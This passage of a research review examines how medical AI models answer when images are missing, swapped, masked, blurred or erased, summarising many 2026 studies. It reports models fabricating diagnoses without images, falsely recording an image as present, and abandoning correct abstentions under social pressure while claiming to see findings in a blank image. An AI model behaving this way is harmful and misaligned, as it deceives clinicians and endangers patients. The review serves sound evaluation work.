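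| Chest X-ray | White man, 65 | Always refused | Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, 41 | Normal, 1 |
| Skin mole | No description | Always refused | Benign mole, 16 | Benign mole, 2 |
| Skin mole | White man, 65 | Melanoma, 94 | Melanoma, 40 | Always refused |
| Skin mole | Black man, 65 | Always refused | Seborrheic keratosis (a harmless growth), 58 | Always refused |

Sex could matter as much as age or race. Claude named melanoma in 94 of 100 replies to the older white man but in 5 of 100 to a white woman of the same age. It named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, for 43 of 100 young Black men and 13 of 100 young Black women. One reply described its diagnosis as "suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern."

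Vohra notes that the experiment can't distinguish prejudice in the training text from sound use of disease frequencies. Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans. These differences could explain the direction of the shift, but hardly its size. Sapio cites an estimate that fewer than one mole in 10,000 becomes melanoma. The moles people ask about are presumably more worrying than average, but a program that used disease frequencies sensibly would still call most of them benign.

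Vohra made the models answer in a fixed form, with separate fields for the diagnosis, the reasoning and whether an image was present. Of Claude's 94 replies that diagnosed the older white man's mole, 62 acknowledged in the reasoning that the image was missing but still put a disease in the diagnosis field. All 100 of Claude's replies for this case also marked the image as present. A doctor who read the reasoning would see the warning, but it would be lost if a program copied only the diagnosis into the patient's record. GPT-5.4 invented a diagnosis for the young Black man's X-ray in 77 replies, and none of them acknowledged that the image was missing.

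Claude gave melanoma diagnoses when Vohra wrote "skin mole," but it refused all 100 times when the wording was "skin lesion." GPT-5.4's answers hardly changed. For a 65-year-old woman described as brown, it diagnosed seborrheic keratosis in 62 replies about a mole and 65 about a lesion. A tester who used only "lesion" would have concluded that Claude was safe on this question, so a single wording is not enough to test a model.

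### Test scores without images

Medical benchmarks are supposed to measure how well a model reads images. Asadi and colleagues checked this by leaving the images out and calculating a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions (44%) without seeing the images, compared with 61.5% with them. Its mirage score, the share of its accuracy that it kept without images, was therefore 71%. Across six benchmarks, three of them medical, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images. Mirage scores tended to be higher on the medical benchmarks than on the general ones.

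Guessing accounts for part of this. A model that gets 75% of yes-or-no questions right with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 67%, even though it has learned nothing from the text. Still, GPT-5.1's 44% on MicroVQA is about twice what random guessing would achieve, so the questions must contain clues. The answer options alone can also contain clues. In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 the five options from text-only specialist examination questions without the questions themselves, and it picked the right one 43% of the time.

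Asadi and colleagues then trained a model to exploit such clues. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On unseen test questions, it outscored every leading multimodal model and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. They chose a base model released about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorized the questions before this training.

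The text-only model's result seriously undermines the benchmark as a measure of reading X-rays. It doesn't show that the other models ignore X-rays. Nor does it show that the text-only model knows more radiology than a radiologist, since that model was trained on 100,000 examples of how these questions are written. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports a milder version of the result, in which a language model that received no images outscored two of the multimodal systems in the same test.

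To find questions that a model can answer from the text alone, researchers often tell it that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image without telling the model. GPT-5.1 did worse when told to guess on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of the 30 academic subjects, better in five and equally well in two.

They suggest that a model behaves differently when it assumes there is an image, using patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing. But they tested only one model, and the wording of the guessing prompt may explain part of the difference. That prompt included both a statement that the image had been removed and an instruction to answer from the image provided. Whatever the cause, testing a model by asking it to guess can underestimate how much it can answer without the image.

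#### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for making comparisons fairer:

1. Give every model in the comparison the whole benchmark without images or any warning that they are missing.
2. Remove every question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. Test all the models on the remaining questions, this time with the images.

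B-Clean can also remove questions that a specially trained text-only model can answer, but the reported results do not include this optional step. When three models were compared, B-Clean removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM (a test of expert medical knowledge) and 75% in MMMU-Pro. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, and the ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

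The share removed exaggerates how many questions can be answered from their text alone, because one model's lucky guess is enough to remove a question. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to five models and found that it removed 61% of multiple-choice questions, whereas pure guessing would have removed 70%. The rule removed 17.5% of open-ended questions, which is a better indication because blind guesses rarely succeed on them.

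A low score on the cleaned benchmark does not measure how well a model reads images in general. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The cleaning procedure keeps only questions that every model got wrong without an image, and these probably include many whose wording points to a wrong answer. A model that still relies partly on the wording will then do worse than chance.

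Asadi and colleagues present B-Clean as a way to compare a set of models with each other, not as an absolute measure. Adding another model to the set would remove more questions and could change every score, so a model from outside the set can't be fairly compared with the others afterwards.

#### Whether the models use the images they receive

A model that scores well without images may still use them when it has them. *PathoJev* (2026) reports two versions of a pathology model that scored almost the same on the PathVQA benchmark with images, 94.6% and 95.1%. Without images, the smaller version fell to 62.1% and the larger one only to 86.2%. The larger version may use the images just as well as the smaller one but be better at inferring the answer from the text.

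The clearest evidence that a recent model does use medical images comes from Pokrywka and colleagues. They collected 286 questions with images from Polish specialist examinations and picked out 140 whose answers depend mainly on the image. On these, GPT-5.6 scored 54% without the image and 74% with it. With extended reasoning switched off, it scored 43% and 72%. Reasoning raised the score mainly when the image was missing, so it reduced the benefit of having the image from 29 percentage points to 19. This does not show that reasoning made the model use the images less.

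Other models gained less. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, rose from 45% to 52% on the same questions. The prompt required every model to reply with a single letter and did not mention when an image was missing. The experiment therefore measures how much the images helped, but it can't show whether GPT-5.6 would have declined to answer if allowed to.

The choice of benchmark also affects how important the images appear. For every combination of model and benchmark that Asadi and colleagues tested, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Their version of VQA-RAD contained only yes-or-no questions. Ahmed and colleagues used a version in which nearly half the questions were open-ended. Their five models averaged 31% without images and 67% with them, so the 36-point gain from images was greater than the accuracy without them.

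Accuracy can also understate what a model loses without the image. *OpenMedReason* (2026) replaced the images in its benchmark with blanks and scored both the final answers and the reasoning, using a checklist for each case. Accuracy fell by roughly 25% for all five models, while reasoning scores fell by 30% to 51%. Scores for general medical knowledge fell least, and those for descriptions of the image and arguments based on them fell most. Asadi and colleagues had found that invented descriptions looked no different from real ones. The two findings are compatible because the checklist records what the real image contains, information that a doctor who has only the model's answer lacks.

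A model can also answer from the text alone when the image is present, and a reader can't tell this from the answer itself. *Mirage Probes* (2026) extends the word "mirage" to such cases and identifies them indirectly, by comparing the model's responses with and without the image. A cardiac system that Asadi and colleagues cite uses a similar comparison to check its answers.

### Refusals under pressure

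Even a model that notices a missing image may not stick to its refusal to answer. In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) retested one of the models from the earlier study, without naming it, on the 60 Italian examination questions. They replaced each image with a white rectangle of the same size, and the instructions explicitly allowed the model to abstain if an image was absent or unreadable.

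The model detected the blank image in 35 of the 60 cases but still gave a confident answer in 29 of those. It abstained on six questions in one run and on four in a second run with identical instructions. With the real images, it never abstained at the start.

Felizzi and colleagues then challenged each response for ten turns. In one run, they told the model that three independent specialists had reviewed the case and agreed on a specific different answer. In the other, they only asked repeatedly whether it was sure and told it to reconsider. There were only ten abstentions, and the model abandoned all of them under both kinds of pressure.

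In one transcript, the model first reported that a heart tracing was blank and listed the features it couldn't assess. After a single challenge, it agreed that the findings "visible in the image" fitted the diagnosis given by three specialists. Accepting the specialists' word could be reasonable for a model that has no image, provided that it names them as its source, but this model attributed the findings to the blank image.

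Simply expressing doubt led to stranger results on the same question. When asked whether it was sure, the model wrote that it could now make out an irregular heart rhythm on the white rectangle. Two turns later, it wrote that the image seemed empty and that it had tried to see something that perhaps wasn't there, then chose another answer. It changed its answer on all ten turns.

The experiment mainly tested whether a model defends an answer more firmly when it has seen the image. If so, a doctor could expose an unsupported answer by challenging it. The first expression of doubt changed 63% of answers with the real image and 52% with the blank one, the opposite of what such a test would need. The invented specialists changed 94% and 98% respectively, which is so close to 100% that it leaves little room for a difference.

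A second model, from another company, was much harder to sway. On 38 of the questions, it changed 34% of its answers in response to the invented specialists when given the real image and 37% when given the blank one. For both models, how firmly they held to their answers did not indicate whether they had been given a real image.

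## Experiments that mask, blur or swap the image

Removing an image shows what a model writes without one, but not whether the model uses an image it is given. To test that, researchers can keep the question fixed and alter the image. If they hide or replace the evidence for an answer and the answer stays the same, the model probably based it on something else.

Some hospital faults, such as a blurred X-ray or one filed under the wrong patient's name, are more like an altered image than a missing one.

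### Swapping in another patient's X-ray

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* tested eight open-weight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Five received both the X-ray and the question, two language models received only the question, and an image classifier received only the X-ray. For questions about whether a finding was present, the researchers also replaced the X-ray with one from another patient. The correct answer for that patient was the same in a same-label swap and the opposite in an opposite-label swap.

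The study reports two rates for the questions that a system answered correctly with the original X-ray. The unrelated-image answer rate is the share of those answers that stay the same after a swap to another X-ray with the same label. The opposite-label flip rate is the share that change after a swap to an X-ray with the opposite label.

Suppose a model correctly answers 100 questions about pneumothorax. After same-label swaps it repeats 80 of its answers, so its unrelated-image answer rate is 80%. After opposite-label swaps it changes 50, so its flip rate is 50%. Because it also changed 20 answers when only the patient was different, only the 30-percentage-point difference is evidence that its answers follow the finding. A perfect reader would score 100% on both rates, while a model that always answers Yes would have an unrelated-image answer rate of 100% and a flip rate of 0%.

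| System | Same answer after same-label swap | Changed answer after opposite-label swap | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (no text) | 82% | 60% | Uses the image |
| Gemma-4-26B | 78% | 54% | Uses the image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76% | 54% | Uses the image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74% | 48% | Uses the image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86% | 15% | Unstable |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100% | 0% | Ignores the image |
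| Two language models (no image) | 100% | 0% | Ignores the image |

Even the four systems that use the image left about half of their correct answers unchanged when the new X-ray made the opposite answer correct. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about equally often whether or not the finding changed. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, received every X-ray but always answered Yes. The systems fell into the same groups on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a second collection of X-rays.

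A simpler version of the test replaces the X-ray with one from a random patient. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) found that this changed 31% of MedGemma-4B's answers and 20% of the larger MedGemma-27B's. Those figures are hard to interpret because the correct answer is often the same for both patients, in which case the model is right to keep its answer. Same-label and opposite-label swaps solve that problem, but they leave some doubt about what the model responds to, since patients with a finding also tend to have other signs of illness on their X-rays, such as tubes and monitoring wires.

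The swap test measures whether a model uses the image, not whether it can detect a mix-up. If a patient's file contains another patient's X-ray, a model that reads the image perfectly will report the other patient's lungs. A model that ignores the image will give the same answer it would have given with the correct X-ray, so neither model alerts the doctor to the error.

#### Noise, a cat and no image at all

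The audit also removed the X-ray or replaced it with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Gemma-4-26B declined every question about a finding when the X-ray was missing. It usually declined when shown the cat too, writing "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest." But it declined only 840 of the 1,852 questions paired with noise and answered "No" to the rest.

Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B also answered No whenever they answered a question about a finding in the noise or cat image. But with no image, Qwen answered Yes 30% of the time and MedGemma 8%. LLaVA-Med-7B kept answering Yes. The image classifier, which cannot decline, reported disease in 84% of its readings of the cat image.

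The same corrupted file could therefore cause false reassurance with one system and a false alarm with another. These default answers also affect accuracy when researchers remove the image. A model that defaults to No will seem to rely heavily on the image if most of the test's correct answers are Yes, and hardly at all if most are No.

#### Comparison with radiologists

The mix of correct answers in a test can also distort comparisons with doctors. Three radiologists read 80 X-rays that all showed the finding they were asked about, and answered 81%, 74% and 59% of the questions correctly. LLaVA-Med-7B answered Yes to every question and so scored 100%.

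On a set of 200 X-rays, half with the finding and half without, two of the radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%. Even the systems that use the image did not read it well. They detected the finding about as often as the radiologists did, but they also reported it in 40% to 49% of the patients who didn't have it.

### Hiding the evidence

The swap audit also ran a narrower test than replacing the whole X-ray, hiding only the part that shows the finding. It used 452 X-rays on which radiologists had drawn a box around the finding. Blacking out the box changed between 17.5% and 33.5% of the correct answers of the three vision-language models that use the image. A black box of the same size in a far corner changed only 3% to 10%. The location of the black box clearly mattered, but most correct answers did not change when the marked area was hidden.

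Radiologists also often gave the same answer after the box was blacked out, so an unchanged answer is weaker evidence against a model than it first appears. On 100 of these X-rays, masking changed 38% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13% of another's. The researchers had asked them to judge from the rest of the image when the box covered the relevant region, and they often could, because some diseases spread across the lungs and the boxes were imprecise. When two radiologists checked a sample of 120 boxes, one judged that only 58 covered the finding's main location, and the other only 47.

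In *MedVIGIL*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat answering from the rest of the image as an error. They built 300 cases from public collections of X-rays, scans and other medical images, and turned them into 2,556 multiple-choice questions. Three radiologists wrote and checked the material. Sixteen models answered the questions, as did a fourth radiologist from another medical center who hadn't seen them before. Each question has five options, including a safe one, which is to reject the question or say that the image doesn't show enough to answer it.

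In one pair of tests, a gray rectangle covers either the relevant region of the image or everything else. The correct choice is the original answer when only the region is visible, and the safe option when the region is masked. One case asks whether a head CT shows mass effect, meaning something is pressing on the brain. With the region masked, the radiologist and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the safe option, while GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash answered yes.

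The table also includes the benchmark's silent-failure rate, which comes from a separate set of questions.

| | Correct with only the region visible | Chose the safe option with the region masked | Silent-failure rate (false-premise questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 91.0% | 86.5% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.6% | 41.7% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.0% | 13.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.9% | 49.0% | 36.8% |
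| GPT-4o | 40.6% | 37.0% | 53.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 35.9% | 7.3% | 43.0% |

GPT-5.5 did best of the models with the region masked, but it still gave an ordinary answer about half the time. Jiang and colleagues subtract the second column from the first and call the result visual grounding, meaning reliance on the relevant part of the image. This is a poor measure by itself, because a model that never declines scores close to zero in the second column and gets a large difference. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite has the largest difference, at 49.5 points, while the radiologist has only 4.5. LLaVA-Med-7B gets 28.6 points, although it ignored the X-ray in the swap audit. Jiang and colleagues recognize the problem and combine the difference with the masked score in their overall rating, but the two columns are more informative separately.

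A smaller experiment with 80 cases and three models covered the region in stages. With the whole image visible, GPT-5.5 chose the safe option in 2.5% of cases. This rose to 9% with a third of the region covered, 25% with two thirds covered and 59% with all of it covered. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a similar level, and Gemini 3 Flash reached 42.5%. The models respond to the loss of evidence, but often only when nearly all of it is gone. Gemini 3 Flash chose the same ordinary answer at every stage when asked about a pneumothorax at the top of the right lung.

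### Questions that contradict the image

MedVIGIL's silent-failure rate measures how often a model accepts a false premise in a question. For example, one question asks how large the left pneumothorax is, but the X-ray shows one at the top of the right lung. The safe option points out the mistake, and the rate is the share of such questions on which the model chooses any other option. The images in these questions are intact, so the rate doesn't measure what happens when an image is missing, masked or blurred.

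The errors were more common where they would do more harm. Jiang and colleagues divided the questions into five levels of clinical risk. GPT-4o accepted 14% of the false premises at the lowest level, which covers matters such as the type of scan, and 69% at the highest, which covers emergencies. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 4% and 28%, and the radiologist accepted 0% and 12%.

A model can reject a false premise without checking the image. DeepSeek-V4-Pro received only the text, yet it chose the safe option on 62% of these questions, compared with 47% for GPT-4o with the images. Rejecting the question is a reasonable answer when the image is missing, and the wording of that option may also make it stand out. The silent-failure rate therefore depends on how readily a model challenges the question as well as how well it reads the image.

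### Erasing a lesion

A gray or black rectangle reveals to a model that part of an image has been hidden. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, avoided this with inpainting, in which software fills a region with plausible surroundings. They erased lesions such as polyps and tumors from 219 colonoscopy images, X-rays, ultrasounds and other scans. In a second copy of each image, they kept the lesion and inpainted a region of the same shape elsewhere. Comparing the two copies separates the effect of removing the lesion from the effect of traces left by the editing.

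The study tested nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, making it the most up-to-date of these experiments. The models were right on 83% to 89% of the images that contained a lesion. After the lesions were erased, the models still reported them on 41% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 62% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the images. They also reported a lesion on 9% to 31% of images that had never contained one, so a general tendency to answer yes explains only part of the result.

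The main measure is the share of images with the lesion erased on which a model denies the finding or refers the case to a person, minus the same share for the control edits. A perfect model would score 1, and one that responds to both edits alike would score 0. The nine models scored between 0.27 and 0.47. Three of them also ran on 150 of the cases with cautionary instructions, solved examples or the highest reasoning setting, and still reported 37% to 66% of the erased lesions.

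However, some of the erasures may have failed. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who didn't know which images had been edited, checked 36 erasures and reported that the finding was still present in 16. Some of those 16 may be the specialists' errors, since the radiologist also reported findings on 5 of 29 images that had never contained a lesion. On the 20 erasures that the specialists accepted, the nine models together reported the finding 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). The effect therefore seems real, but this evidence comes from only 20 images, and other radiologists are still reading the set.

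The models did much better when the whole image was removed. Gurram and colleagues replaced 183 of the images with plain gray, and every response from all nine models was a request for a better image. This conflicts with the mirage study, in which models described missing images more than 60% of the time. Gurram and colleagues used newer models, and their instructions listed a request for a better image as a possible response. Either difference could explain the result. A model that reliably detects a blank image can still fail to detect the loss of the one detail that matters.

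### Blurring the image step by step

Jiang and colleagues blurred MedVIGIL's images in six steps and gave them to four models, then removed the images altogether. They identified the blur level at which each model had lost at least 80% of the accuracy it gained from having the image. This level was 16 pixels for Qwen3.5-397B, 32 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the medical model HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, and 64 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o kept the benefit of the image longest but still accepted more than half of the false premises, which shows that a model can use an image and still fail to challenge a question that contradicts it.

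On questions that needed the image, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 66% with a clear image, 4% with the heaviest blur and 9% with no image. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model treated the blurred image as evidence and was confidently wrong. That may be right, but declining to answer counts as incorrect on these questions because the original image contained the answer, so a model that sensibly declined nearly all of them could also score 4%.

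The same scoring helps explain another conflict with the mirage study, which found that leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images. On MedVIGIL's original questions, removing the images cut GPT-5.5's accuracy from 75% to 5% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 79% to 16%. Both scores are below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so the models were probably choosing the safe option. The radiologists had also screened out questions whose wording gave away the answer.

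#### The evidence boundary

Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, tried to locate the point at which a model stops being reliable and then to see whether it stops answering. They used three collections: eye photographs graded for diabetic damage, photographs of skin lesions, and yes-or-no radiology questions. Each question included an "I don't know" option. Their procedure has four steps:

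1. Keep only the cases that the model answers correctly and confidently with a clean image.
2. Add noise or blur to each image in steps, ending with a black image.
3. Find the first step at which the share of confident, correct answers is no higher than the score from always choosing the sample's most common answer. This is the evidence boundary.
4. Count how many cases the model still answers at that step, instead of choosing "I don't know."

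Half of the sampled answers to the radiology questions were Yes and half were No, so the boundary was the first step at which no more than 50% of the answers were both confident and correct.

Hao and Floresca define the mirage rate as the share of questions that a model still answers at the boundary. Unlike the mirages described so far, these answers are about an image that the model did receive, though it was damaged, and they count toward the rate even if they are correct.

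| Images | Still answered at the boundary: noise | Of all cases, answered wrongly: noise | Still answered at the boundary: blur | Of all cases, answered wrongly: blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs | 65% | 38% | 16% | 9% |
| Skin lesions | 100% | 64% | 100% | 65% |
| Radiology questions | 84% | 17% | 87% | 20% |

The rates range from 16% to 100%, but they don't all indicate the same danger. With noisy radiology images, about four in five answers counted as mirages were correct. The boundary describes the whole sample, and an individual image may still show enough to answer its question. The skin results are more worrying because the model never chose "I don't know" and was wrong in nearly two thirds of cases.

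All of these figures come from one model, MedGemma. Hao and Floresca also tried LLaVA-Med and Ovis, but the first step left only 24 usable cases for LLaVA-Med across the three collections and none for Ovis. LLaVA-Med was rarely confident and often chose the same option for every image. Ovis nearly always chose "I don't know" on two collections and the same diagnosis on the third.

Even MedGemma's refusals depended on the order of the answer options. When "I don't know" was the last option, the model declined to answer for all 256 completely blacked-out eye photographs. When Hao and Floresca moved that option to the beginning or middle of the list, it declined none. A hospital that tested only one order could wrongly conclude that the model reliably recognizes a black image.

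#### Signals inside the model

Hao and Floresca also examined MedGemma's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an image and a question. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the model would answer or choose "I don't know" at the boundary. They couldn't do this for the skin lesions because the model never declined to answer.

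AUROC here is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case that the model answers than to one that it declines. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.895 to 0.994 on the eye photographs and radiology questions. Activations from the undamaged image were less accurate at predicting whether the model would later answer or decline, at 0.713 to 0.825.

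A high AUROC here means that the probe can predict whether MedGemma will answer, not whether the image contains enough evidence. If the model is about to answer from a useless image, an accurate probe will predict the answer without identifying it as an error. To catch the error, researchers would need to train a probe on cases that experts had marked as readable or unreadable.

### Whether confidence gives a warning

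If models became less confident as images got worse, hospitals could send the uncertain cases to a doctor. *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 40 models, using 24,894 questions and 18 kinds of image damage, such as motion artifacts and low-dose CT noise. Three radiologists set two levels of damage. The milder level left the diagnostic features intact, and the more severe level made diagnosis difficult but still possible.

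Liu and colleagues asked each question repeatedly and measured confidence by how well the answers agreed:

confidence = 1 − H / log K

K is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the answers, which is zero when all the answers are the same and largest when they are spread evenly over the options. With four options, a model that always gives the same answer has a confidence of 1. If it gives one answer eight times out of ten and another answer twice, its confidence is 0.64. The study subtracts accuracy from average confidence. As the damage got worse, accuracy fell but confidence stayed high, so the gap widened.

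This measure reflects consistency, not a model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. The swap audit used the probability each system gave to its answer, and the result was similarly discouraging. Average confidence was slightly lower when a correct answer depended on the region marked by the radiologist than when it didn't. For Qwen3-VL-32B it was 82%, compared with 94% for answers that stayed correct after masking. A confidence threshold would therefore tend to keep the answers that relied less on the marked evidence.

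Hao and Floresca found confidence somewhat more useful. In most of their comparisons, MedGemma's confidence was lower for wrong answers than for right ones. But the pattern reversed with noisy eye photographs. On skin images blurred beyond the boundary, 78.5% of the wrong answers still met the study's standard for confidence.

#### Consistent answers that don't depend on the image

Developers also check whether a model gives the same answer when they reword a question. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) combined this check with removing the image. They call an answer "ideal" if it changes only when the image is removed, "fragile" if it changes in both cases, "dangerous" if it changes in neither, and "worst" if it changes only when the question is reworded.

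LLaVA-Rad, a chest X-ray model, changed its answer on only 1.5% of questions from PadChest, a Spanish collection, when the questions were reworded. The other 98.5% of its answers fell into the dangerous group. Those answers were 82.5% accurate, but always answering Yes would have been 81% accurate. Across five versions of two models and two collections, versions that changed their answers less often tended to have a larger share of answers in the dangerous group (correlation −0.89).

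Part of that correlation follows from the definitions, because only a consistent answer can count as dangerous. The counts for MedGemma on US X-rays suggest the rest is real. Among its consistent answers, the share that stayed the same without the image rose from 45% before training for consistency to 82% after the most extensive version of that training. However, the test set had only 98 questions, and the same kind of training lowered this share for LLaVA-Rad.

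The label "dangerous" is also too strong for a single answer. For the 1,000 patients of whom 20 have a collapsed lung, an ideal model asked for a yes or no would answer "no collapsed lung" every time, with or without the X-ray, and the test would class all 1,000 answers as dangerous. "Ideal" answers aren't necessarily correct either. For one version of MedGemma, only 26% of the ideal answers on the Spanish X-rays were correct, compared with 99.6% of the dangerous ones. The method is better at showing that a test can't tell whether a model uses the image than at identifying which patients are at risk.

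### Basic checks before diagnosis

Before looking for disease, a radiologist checks that the image shows the right part of the body, from the right angle and the right way up. *MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do the same. Each of its 1,880 tasks uses a grid of four or nine images. In some grids, one image doesn't belong, for example because it is upside down or shows a different body part. In the others, nothing is wrong.

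The best of 17 models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged 63% across the five question formats, while a human expert averaged 88%. Most of the models were small or released in 2025 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what the leading models can do now. Scores also depended heavily on the format. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 75% when it could choose a description of the odd image from a list, but 30% when it had to write one.

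False alarms were the greater problem. On the 705 tasks in which nothing was wrong, the expert was right 96% of the time, GPT-4o 23% and Qwen3-VL-8B only 3%. MedGemma 1.5 4B did best of the models, at 64%. A model that flags most normal images would be useless for screening. The grids are also easier in one respect than many hospital errors, such as a single X-ray filed under the wrong name, because the other images in a grid show what the odd one should look like.

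## Tests on hospital records of models that combine scans, labs and vital signs

A fusion model still returns an ordinary-looking score when an X-ray is missing, so only a test can show how much less accurate the model is without it. Researchers usually test a model on real patients' records by hiding some of the inputs and comparing its accuracy with its accuracy on the full records.

### Ways to fill or skip the gap

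The simplest way to handle a missing modality is to use a placeholder. When the chest-pain patient's X-ray fails to upload, the program puts a fixed vector where the encoded X-ray would go. The vector is often all zeros, but it can also be learned with the rest of the model during training to represent "no X-ray". Either way, the placeholder is the same for every patient, so it contains no information about this man's lungs.

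A mask leaves the missing modality out of the calculation altogether. Many fusion models combine modalities by attention, which gives each encoding a weight and adds up the weighted encodings. With a mask, the weight of encoding j is

w_j = m_j × exp(s_j) / Σ m_k × exp(s_k), summed over every encoding k

where s_j is a relevance score that the model computes, and m_j is 1 if the input arrived and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the weights with complete data are 0.5 for the X-ray, 0.3 for the vital signs and 0.2 for the triage note. Without the X-ray they become 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The remaining inputs keep their full strength, which they lose when zeros take up half of the mixture.

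Developers can also handle each combination of available modalities separately. A hospital might run one model for patients with only an X-ray, another for those with only clinical data and a third for those with both. Flex-MoE, a published fusion model, does something similar within a single network by sending each combination to a part that specialises in it. The number of combinations roughly doubles with every modality added.

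The last option is to estimate the missing encoding from the available inputs. Unlike a placeholder, the estimate differs from patient to patient. Estimating the encoding is also a smaller task than generating a whole scan, because the fusion step uses only the encoding.

The choice of what to substitute for a missing input can make a large difference. *Toward Resilient Medical Multimodal AI* (Hou, Moraros and colleagues, 2026) compared learned placeholders with zeros in 1,679 colorectal cancer patients from four centers. Learned placeholders scored 10.1 points higher on the concordance index. This index is the percentage of comparable pairs of patients in which the model gives the higher risk to the patient who has a bad outcome sooner. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100.

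### Modality-dropout training

A placeholder or mask works better if the model has met it before. Modality-dropout training arranges this by removing inputs on purpose. Caruso, Guarrasi and Soda (2026), in *Resilient Vision-Tabular Multimodal Learning under Modality Missingness*, use a version that fits in a few steps:

1. Take a batch of training patients.
2. For each patient who has both an X-ray and clinical data, remove one of the two, chosen at random, with a probability of 30%. Never remove a patient's only modality.
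3. Mask whatever is missing and predict the diagnosis.
4. Adjust the model to reduce its errors, then repeat with the next batch.

In use, the program treats a missing X-ray exactly as it treated the ones that training removed.

Traditional modality dropout randomly removes inputs during training and fills the gaps with zeros. *Learning Contrastive Multimodal Fusion with Improved Modality Dropout* (Gu, Saito and Ma, 2025) replaces the zeros with learned placeholders, one for images and one for tables. It also replaces the random selection with three predictions for every patient (from both modalities, from the image alone and from the table alone), and training reduces the errors of all three at once. This is practical with two modalities because only a small fusion network has to run three times, but ten modalities would have 1,023 combinations.

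Gu and colleagues tested the changes on two tasks: detecting a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, in 1,837 chest CT scans, and predicting lung cancer within one or two years, using data from a screening trial with 64,117 scans. The table gives the AUROC when the model receives the scan but not the tabular data. AUROC here measures how often the model gives a patient with the condition a higher score than a patient without it.

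| Removal during training | Placeholder | Embolism | Cancer in 2 years | Cancer in 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Zeros | 0.797 | 0.714 | 0.707 |
| Random | Learned | 0.796 | 0.728 | 0.741 |
| All combinations | Zeros | 0.800 | 0.716 | 0.738 |
| All combinations | Learned | 0.800 | 0.722 | 0.751 |

Learned placeholders made no difference for embolism and helped somewhat with cancer. An extra stage of pretraining, which makes the encodings of patients with the same diagnosis more similar, raised the one-year figure to 0.780. The paper gives no margins of error for these results, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Training on all combinations also took about 50 passes through the data instead of 300.

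These gains are small compared with the 10-point gain in colorectal cancer, though the two studies use different measures and tasks. One possible reason is that zeros do little harm once a model has trained on thousands of them.

### Lost channels and lost stretches of time

MuteBench, Zheng and colleagues' benchmark for sensor failure, compares six fusion models on nine datasets. Two of the datasets are intensive-care records, and the rest are heart tracings, heart sounds, sleep recordings and data from wearable sensors. To simulate lost channels, the benchmark drops each channel independently with a probability of 20% or 50%. To simulate lost time, it removes blocks lasting 5% to 10% of the recording from each channel until about 20% or 50% of the channel is gone. Zheng and colleagues ran every model on every dataset three times under each condition, including complete data, for a total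 of 810 runs.

The models used MIMIC-IV records to predict whether 5,100 intensive-care patients would die in hospital. They received hourly data on 30 vital signs and laboratory values over 48 hours, along with encodings of an X-ray, a heart tracing and clinical notes. The table gives the AUROC.

| Model | Complete data | 20% of channels lost | 50% of channels lost | 50% of time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
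| FuseMoE | 0.811 | 0.777 | 0.736 | 0.794 |
| Maestro | 0.805 | 0.777 | 0.729 | 0.796 |
| CLIMB | 0.782 | 0.750 | 0.708 | 0.752 |
| Flex-MoE | 0.760 | 0.737 | 0.696 | 0.750 |
| MIRA | 0.741 | 0.725 | 0.681 | 0.744 |
| ShaSpec | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.615 | 0.645 |

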